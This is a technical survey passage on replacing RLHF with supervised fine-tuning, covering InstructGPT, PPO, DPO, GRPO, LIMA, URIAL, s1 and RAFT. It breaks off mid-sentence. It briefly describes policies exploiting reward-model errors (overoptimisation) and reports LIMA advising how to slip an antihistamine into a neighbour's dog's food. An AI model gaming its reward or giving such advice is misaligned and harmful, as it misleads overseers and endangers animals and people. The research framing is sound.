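# Supervised fine-tuning as a substitute for RLHF

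## The stages of RLHF and why researchers tried to stop at the first

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it will not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. Developers therefore train it again, on far smaller amounts of material that people have written or judged. The best-known method for this second round is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

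The first stage is ordinary supervised learning and causes few problems. The later ones need extra models, extra data and a training loop that can collapse. Since 2023 many researchers have asked how much of the benefit a developer could get from the first stage alone, or from a modified version of it. The usual point of reference is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made by taking OpenAI's GPT-3 through all three stages (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

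### One prompt through the three stages

One of their test prompts was a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Plain GPT-3's output was that the ball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

For SFT, a contractor writes a good answer, perhaps that the pumpkin bursts. Prompt and answer together make a demonstration. OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors, and its SFT dataset covered about 13,000 training prompts. Training minimises the loss

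$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad (x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the demonstrated answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer. Reinforcement learning has a word for a model in this role, the policy. Text comes out one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per token. Each update makes "bursts" a little more probable after "the pumpkin". The probability has to come from somewhere, and nothing in the loss settles whether it comes from the magnet answer or from an equally good answer in other words.

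The reward model needs a different kind of data. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the pumpkin question and a labeller ranks them. Suppose one answer is that the pumpkin bursts and another is that too many factors are unknown to tell. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, which yields up to 36 preference pairs per prompt, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model $r_\phi$ gives each answer a single number. To connect the numbers with the rankings, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

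$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

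The third stage then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a restraint the policy may settle on a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

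$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Say the reference model bursts the pumpkin with probability 0.2 and hedges with probability 0.8, and the bursting answer scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bursting answer's factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the hedging answer's, and its probability rises to 0.65.

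The divergence in this objective marks a real difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. The KL divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$ is $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, and its value depends on their order. If demonstrators give two good answers equally often and a policy gives the first 99% of the time, the forward divergence, with the demonstrators as $p$, is 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reverse divergence, with the policy as $p$, is only 0.64. Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy that neglects answers people give. Reverse KL penalizes that neglect much less, but it heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that are rare under the other distribution.

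SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, because its loss differs from that divergence only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this for pretraining, and the same algebra applies to demonstrations. The RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. In psychological terms, the paper describes SFT as a behaviourist method that copies what people do and RLHF as an attempt to recover the objective behind their behaviour.

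Nobody can use the exact solution directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. RLHF gets there, or part of the way, by trial. The policy answers the pumpkin question, the reward model scores the answer, and a further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect at each point along the way. The gap between outcome and expectation is the advantage $A_t$ of token $t$. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. InstructGPT's algorithm for this was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose main device is a limit on each step. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the answer. PPO maximises the average of

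$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, OpenAI's setting, raising a good token's probability by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that maximising the ratio without this limit would lead to excessively large updates.

### What the raters preferred

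Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare other models' answers with those of their largest SFT model, which had 175 billion parameters. The labellers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, give or take two points. That is a wide margin for such noisy judgements, since training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A separate group of labellers who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way.

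That result became the benchmark for every later substitute, but the two models were not trained on equal terms. The RLHF model's training included rankings on 33,000 prompts and another 31,000 prompts for practice, which the SFT model's did not. It also used about twelve times as much computation. The experiment therefore shows that the second and third stages together add a good deal, but not whether the gain comes from the preference data or from using reinforcement learning to train on them. Most of the substitutes start from that question. Ouyang and colleagues noticed it too, and their list of open questions included expert iteration, in which a model trains repeatedly on the best of its own attempts, and simpler imitation of a subset of the comparison data.

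In a less-noticed comparison from the same paper, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN. These models won only 26.8% and 29.8% of the time against the same baseline. All three supervised models were the same size, but the one trained on 13,000 well-chosen prompts beat the two trained on a million examples by roughly as much as the RLHF model beat it. The results of SFT evidently vary widely depending on what the model imitates.

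### Why anyone wanted a substitute

One complaint about PPO is that it needs at least four models. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the policy and value models, which are trained, and the reward and reference models, which stay frozen. SFT needs only the policy. OpenAI reduced the computing load by pairing its 175-billion-parameter policy with 6-billion-parameter reward and value models, but a developer still has to run all four models together and generate new text throughout training.

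PPO is also hard to train stably. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe repeated failed runs and a strong sensitivity to settings, which they trace to sparse reward (a whole answer earns one score) and inefficient exploration among many possible words. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes similar trouble. The team ran PPO with three random seeds and kept the best model. Batch sizes of 128 and 2,048 both made training unstable. In the failed runs, reward dropped suddenly and never recovered, and the value model's error rose sharply before or during the collapse. Zheng and colleagues found that limiting how far the policy moves was the key to stability, and their modified version, PPO-max, trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters steadily. PPO could therefore be made stable, but doing so took expertise that many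 groups did not have.

The remaining, deeper complaint is that the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score will exploit its mistakes. InstructGPT's actual reply to the pumpkin question is a small example. The finished model answered that no one could accurately predict the result, listed the size, weight and density of the ball among the unknowns, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, which taught the reward model to favour hedging. In the worked example above, if the hedge had scored a point higher instead of a point lower, the same formula would have raised its probability from 0.8 to 0.97.

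Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. As the policy optimised the proxy's score, the true score, given by the larger model, first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and its data. It therefore peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and further optimisation lowers it. The KL penalty did not help, because it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

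How far a policy can safely drift depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the humans and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats of extra divergence.

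This third complaint is a weaker argument for substitutes than it first appears. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, which uses no reinforcement learning. It samples $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Any supervised method that uses a reward model to select its training examples also inherits the reward model's errors.

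### GRPO and DPO as partial economies

Two later algorithms simplify RLHF without going back to plain SFT. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy answers the same question many times (64 in that work), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of the 64 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 64 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

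Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, goes further and removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling during training. It turns the exact solution around. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss that one can apply to the policy itself. Write $s_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far the policy has raised the log-probability of an answer above the reference model's figure. The loss is then

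$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as close to supervised learning, and in daily use it is, with a fixed dataset, one loss and two models in memory. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on summarisation and dialogue. However, DPO is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true score.

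### What counts as a substitute

*DeepSeekMath* also describes all these methods in one framework. Each method updates the policy along the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ for the tokens of an answer, multiplied by a weight. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how they set the weight.

| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on an answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed set of demonstrations | Always 1 |
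| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The SFT model, before training | 1 if it passes a check, otherwise 0 |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The policy as it stands | 1 if it passes a check, otherwise 0 |
| DPO | Pairs, usually from the SFT model | Positive for the winner, negative for the loser, larger when the policy ranks them wrongly |
| GRPO | The policy as it stands, in groups | Reward relative to the group, positive or negative |
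| PPO | The policy as it stands | Advantage, positive or negative |

The middle column shows whether training is offline, using a dataset that exists beforehand, or online, using new answers sampled from the model as it changes (on-policy data). This distinction is separate from the one between supervised and reinforcement learning, since rejection-sampling fine-tuning can be done either way. On a math model with 1.3 billion parameters, the online form matched the offline one early in training and performed clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from the SFT model.

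Algebra alone does not separate SFT from reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT gradient is itself a policy gradient. Its reward is zero unless the policy reproduces the demonstration exactly, in which case the reward is one divided by the probability of doing so. A usable definition therefore has to be based on the purpose of the update. A method is a substitute for RLHF if its update raises the likelihood of target answers. Developers may filter those answers, label them by quality, weight them, or contrast them with the model's own output. Fine-tuning on answers picked by a reward model qualifies because it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning.

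DPO falls just outside and serves as a comparison. Its loss depends only on the margin between the winning and losing answers, so it can go down while both become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. Self-play methods sit on the border because they use the same data as SFT but a loss much like DPO's. The winner is always a demonstration and the loser is an answer the model has just produced, so nobody has to label preferences.

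### Two bars

Researchers who report that a substitute "matches RL" may mean that it matches RLHF on human preference, the standard InstructGPT set, which is measured by win rate. They may instead mean that it matches reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is measured by accuracy, mostly in mathematics and programming. This method replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) distinguish the two in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. They find RLHF still dominant for alignment and credit verifiable rewards with the gains in step-by-step reasoning. Jiang and colleagues write a single objective for both, with a reward that may be learned or specified by hand. This is convenient for theory but hides differences that matter for a substitute.

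A checker makes far fewer mistakes than a reward model, so drift is much less of a concern. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to do mathematics with tools, takes its reward from a rule-based verifier and omits the KL penalty. Filtering also becomes more trustworthy, because solutions that pass the check have correct final answers, if not always sound reasoning, while a reward model selects whatever it scores highly. However, no checker can grade the pumpkin answer.

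Evidence that a method meets one standard is therefore weak evidence that it meets the other. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO beat online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and attributes this to GRPO's graded weights, which also penalise wrong answers. Both benchmarks in that comparison were mathematical, so the result does not show whether filtered fine-tuning would have satisfied OpenAI's labellers. Testing that would require experiments with human or human-like judges.

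## The view that a small set of good demonstrations is enough

OpenAI's success with 13,000 well-chosen prompts suggested that better demonstrations might make the later stages of RLHF unnecessary. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea much further in *LIMA*, fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations with the ordinary SFT loss and no preference data.

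They expect this to work because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model has been trained on textbooks, forum arguments, jokes and lists of unanswered questions, and it can continue text in any of these styles. Its training data presumably also included enough about cannonballs and pumpkins for it to describe what happens when one hits the other. If so, fine-tuning only has to make it write like someone who answers questions, and a fairly small number of examples should be enough for that.

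### A thousand examples

The researchers took most of the demonstrations from human-written web pages: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they took only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any written in the first person.

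The SFT loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside, so the process still included a little human feedback.

The main test used 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another system's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better.

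| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or tied | Other answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |

LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples with machine-generated answers. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half excellent and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements.

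"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested which properties of the data mattered by training 7-billion-parameter models on different sets and having ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher than models trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. They also outscored models trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples, which have good answers but only "how to" prompts, although the two sites differ in other ways too. The grade stayed flat as the training set grew sixteenfold. However, the grading instructions reserved the top grade for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so the grade could level off once a model has learned the format, even if something else is still improving.

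Adding a few examples could help a lot when the training data lacked a format. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies in live chats failed. After the team added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, 1 of its 46 replies failed. Thirty dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model much about the world, so this result is some of the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis.

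LIMA did worse on safety. Its training set had 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user complained of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues observe that the model was more likely to fail when the bad intent was implicit, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak answer.

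### What the result implies about RLHF

Zhou and colleagues found it striking that LIMA beat DaVinci003, since RLHF was supposedly the superior method. But LIMA was built on LLaMA 65B, and DaVinci003 on a different pretrained model. If LLaMA 65B was the better starting point, LIMA could have won even if RLHF had helped DaVinci003 a great deal. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require comparing LIMA with an RLHF-trained LLaMA 65B, which the study did not include. The InstructGPT comparison, whatever its other flaws, is better evidence because both models started from GPT-3.

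Ties are also counted in LIMA's favour in these percentages. Bard won 42% of its comparisons with LIMA outright, so if raters called more than 16% of those pairs a tie, Bard won more often than LIMA did. Most of the test prompts came from colleagues of the people who wrote training examples, and Zhou et al. acknowledge that the two groups shared some assumptions because of their contact.

Even if the hypothesis is true and alignment only selects a format, it does not follow that demonstrations are the best way to select it. RLHF starts from the same pretrained model, and rankings may identify the style people like best more reliably than a thousand examples of what the researchers thought they would like. The hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether imitation can replace reinforcement learning.

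### Alignment by prompt alone

If alignment is only a matter of format, a good prompt might achieve it without training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by measuring how much alignment changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they checked how highly the untuned Llama-2 ranked the chat model's choice, given the question and the answer so far. The chat model's token was the untuned model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words of manner or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Two models trained only with SFT differed from their untuned versions at a similarly small share of positions, and on similar words.

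This measure favors the hypothesis. At every step the untuned model was given the chat model's text to continue, so the test shows that it could continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one unaided. Changing 8% of tokens may also alter an answer substantially. That is about 20 tokens in a 250-token answer, and a single "cannot" can turn compliance into refusal.

Lin and colleagues' second experiment is more persuasive. They wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers in a friendly, well-organised style. They gave it to untuned models and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade the answers out of 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With URIAL, the untuned Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own SFT version. The untuned Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version.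 On the weaker Llama-2-7b, the RLHF version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33. Unlike in the LIMA study, both sides of each comparison had the same pretrained model.

However, Lin and colleagues based the prompt partly on models trained with RLHF. They adapted its instructions from those for Llama-2-chat and modelled the layout of its examples on ChatGPT's tendency to answer in lists, which they suppose came from its reward model. Three examples may be enough to pass on a style that people like once reinforcement learning has found it, but that does not show that anyone would have found the style without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also found that untuned models with URIAL were weak at mathematics and code, and they did not recommend the prompt as a general replacement for training. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that URIAL still trailed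 instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a standard test of chat models, and that the gap was especially clear for more capable pretrained models. Better-chosen examples narrowed the gap.

### The objection that imitation copies style

The good results of both LIMA and URIAL come from judges who read an answer and decide how much they like it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such judges can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than the untuned ones, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the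 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when sampled again. GPT-4 rated 98% of that imitator's answers as authoritative in tone. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the imitator's content was completely wrong.

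Gudibande and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and they found that a larger pretrained model helped far more than extra imitation data. They object to the evidence from preference ratings, because crowd workers without expertise or much time may miss confident errors. LIMA used a much larger pretrained model than theirs and mostly human-written demonstrations, so it may have been less prone to such errors, but its raters were also crowd workers.

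Narrow imitation worked much better. About 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on answers containing facts it did not learn in pretraining may train it to guess.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested LIMA's data on problems with right and wrong answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. The mathematics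 copy had an advantage in the accuracy comparison because it was trained on the same kind of problem. GPT-4o's preference for the less accurate copy is still remarkable, although on questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors fell sharply after 100 examples and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands, with accuracy following a power law. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification that holds for style but not for ability.

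### Small datasets for reasoning

Early in 2025 two projects cast doubt on that division by getting large gains in hard mathematics from about a thousand examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, write a solution to each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest from a range of subject areas, favouring long solutions. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when they made the model reason for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait". OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 44.6%.

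Selection mattered a great deal, as the team's comparison of training sets shows:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 examples chosen for diversity alone | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |

With only 30 AIME problems, the differences in that column are uncertain, and the full set could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than the selected thousand. By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the selected solutions were correct. A model that improves this much when nearly half its demonstrations are wrong is probably learning to work at length and check itself more than it is learning mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already supplied the ability to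 reason and that fine-tuning activated it, and they themselves compare this to LIMA.

*LIMO* (2025) makes the same argument with a model that scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on 817 examples. The paper adds that the model needs both rich knowledge from pretraining and enough room to write out its thinking. That might explain why Raghavendra and colleagues got different results with the short solutions of GSM8K, though none of these studies compared short and long solutions directly.

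*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1 that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. The experiment does not quite support such a strong conclusion, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through instruction tuning. The demonstrations also came from a finished reasoning model. In a later version, s1.1, the team replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also records, and DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on a very large scale. The student model needed no reinforcement learning because the teacher had already been through it. This spares a developer who can use such a teacher a lot of work, but it is little evidence that SFT could have produced the first model of that kind. The problem does not arise for most of LIMA's demonstrations, which people wrote.

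Imitation could do better than it did with a thousand examples. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained by SFT alone on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a thousand examples could be enough to match that score.

### Measuring how superficial alignment is

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which does not specify what counts as knowledge or how little training counts as superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining only its last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of token. Retraining that layer was enough to reproduce aligned models' safety behaviour and avoidance of toxic language, but the retrained models still scored below the aligned ones on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA,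 a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the last layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line, and propose to measure information instead. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

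This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target given access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, all of which count towards its length. Alignment is superficial to the extent that short programs reach high scores. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound.

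Some of the limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three pretrained models in the study had scored above 29.6% unaided. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of one photograph, reached 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. This partly reconciles the two sides. A little information is enough for most of the performance, but the last few points may require far more, which is roughly what Raghavendra and colleagues had seen.

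The measure also includes only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A small set of extra weights counts as a short program even if a developer needed a very large dataset to train it. Low complexity therefore does not mean that a few demonstrations are enough. The extra weights could also, in principle, come from reinforcement learning as easily as from imitation.

The same study compared models before and after their developers' full post-training. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, 58.4%. The post-trained model reached 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte changed its score little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easy to reach, though they note that the developers had included training data for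 GSM8K.

Two members of the LIMA team, Chunting Zhou and Luke Zettlemoyer, later worked on *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024), a method that keeps the hypothesis but no longer relies on demonstrations alone. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 demonstrations and used 4,000 human-graded answers to train a judge. In each further round, the model wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the judge picked the best answer to each prompt for the next round of fine-tuning. After ten rounds, the model averaged 8.22 on a set of chat benchmarks. Meta's official Llama 3 8B Instruct, built from the same pretrained model using millions of human annotations, averaged 8.25. Yasunaga and colleagues conclude, much as Zhou's team had, that the pretrained model already has enough knowledge, but they used a judge's feedback to elicit it.

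## The view that feedback should choose the training examples

ALMA's use of a judge to pick the training examples follows an idea that several groups put forward in 2023. Its supporters accept that human feedback teaches a model something that demonstrations do not, but they doubt that a developer needs reinforcement learning to use it. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that the reward model is the crucial component of RLHF, because it extends a limited number of human judgements to answers that nobody has judged. They also suggest that PPO may be unnecessary and may cause some of RLHF's instability. If they are right, a developer can use the reward model to pick the language model's best answers and then train on those with a supervised loss.

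### RAFT step by step

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest method of this kind, reward-ranked fine-tuning. Each round begins with a batch of prompts, 2,048 in the paper's language experiments. The current model writes $K$ answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. RAFT then fine-tunes the model on only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The updated model answers a new batch, and the rounds continue until the reward stops rising.

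Dong and colleagues justify the repeated sampling with a result from offline reinforcement learning theory. A model trained on a fixed dataset can rival the best possible policy only if the dataset covers what that policy would do. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so no dataset of demonstrations comes close to that coverage. The model's own samples are easy to generate, and they improve as the model does.

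Suppose $K = 4$ and the model answers the cannonball question as follows. The scores are invented, and the last column gives the advantages GRPO would compute from them.

| Answer | Score | Weight in RAFT | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pumpkin bursts and pieces fly everywhere | 1.4 | 1 | +0.88 |
| The ball punches a hole straight through | 1.1 | 0 | +0.66 |
| Too many factors are unknown to tell | 0.4 | 0 | +0.13 |
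| The ball bounces off, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet | −2.0 | 0 | −1.67 |

RAFT trains only on the first answer. It discards the second, which is nearly as good, along with the magnet answer, whereas GRPO's largest adjustment would be to make the magnet answer less probable. RAFT also ignores the size of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten or adding five to each would change nothing, because the same answer would still come first. Dong and colleagues count this as an advantage over PPO, which is sensitive to reward scale. When they added random noise to the rewards, PPO converged much more slowly and RAFT changed little.

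### How far one round moves the model

Keeping the best of $n$ samples amounts to sampling from a new distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact form for the case where no two answers have the same score:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^{-}(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ is the probability that it scores lower. The reference model from the earlier example bursts the pumpkin with probability 0.2 and hedges with probability 0.8. The best of four samples is a hedge only if all four are hedges, which has probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The probability of bursting therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.59, close to the 0.65 that the exact RLHF solution gave with $\beta = 0.5$.

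The distance from the reference model has a simple limit:

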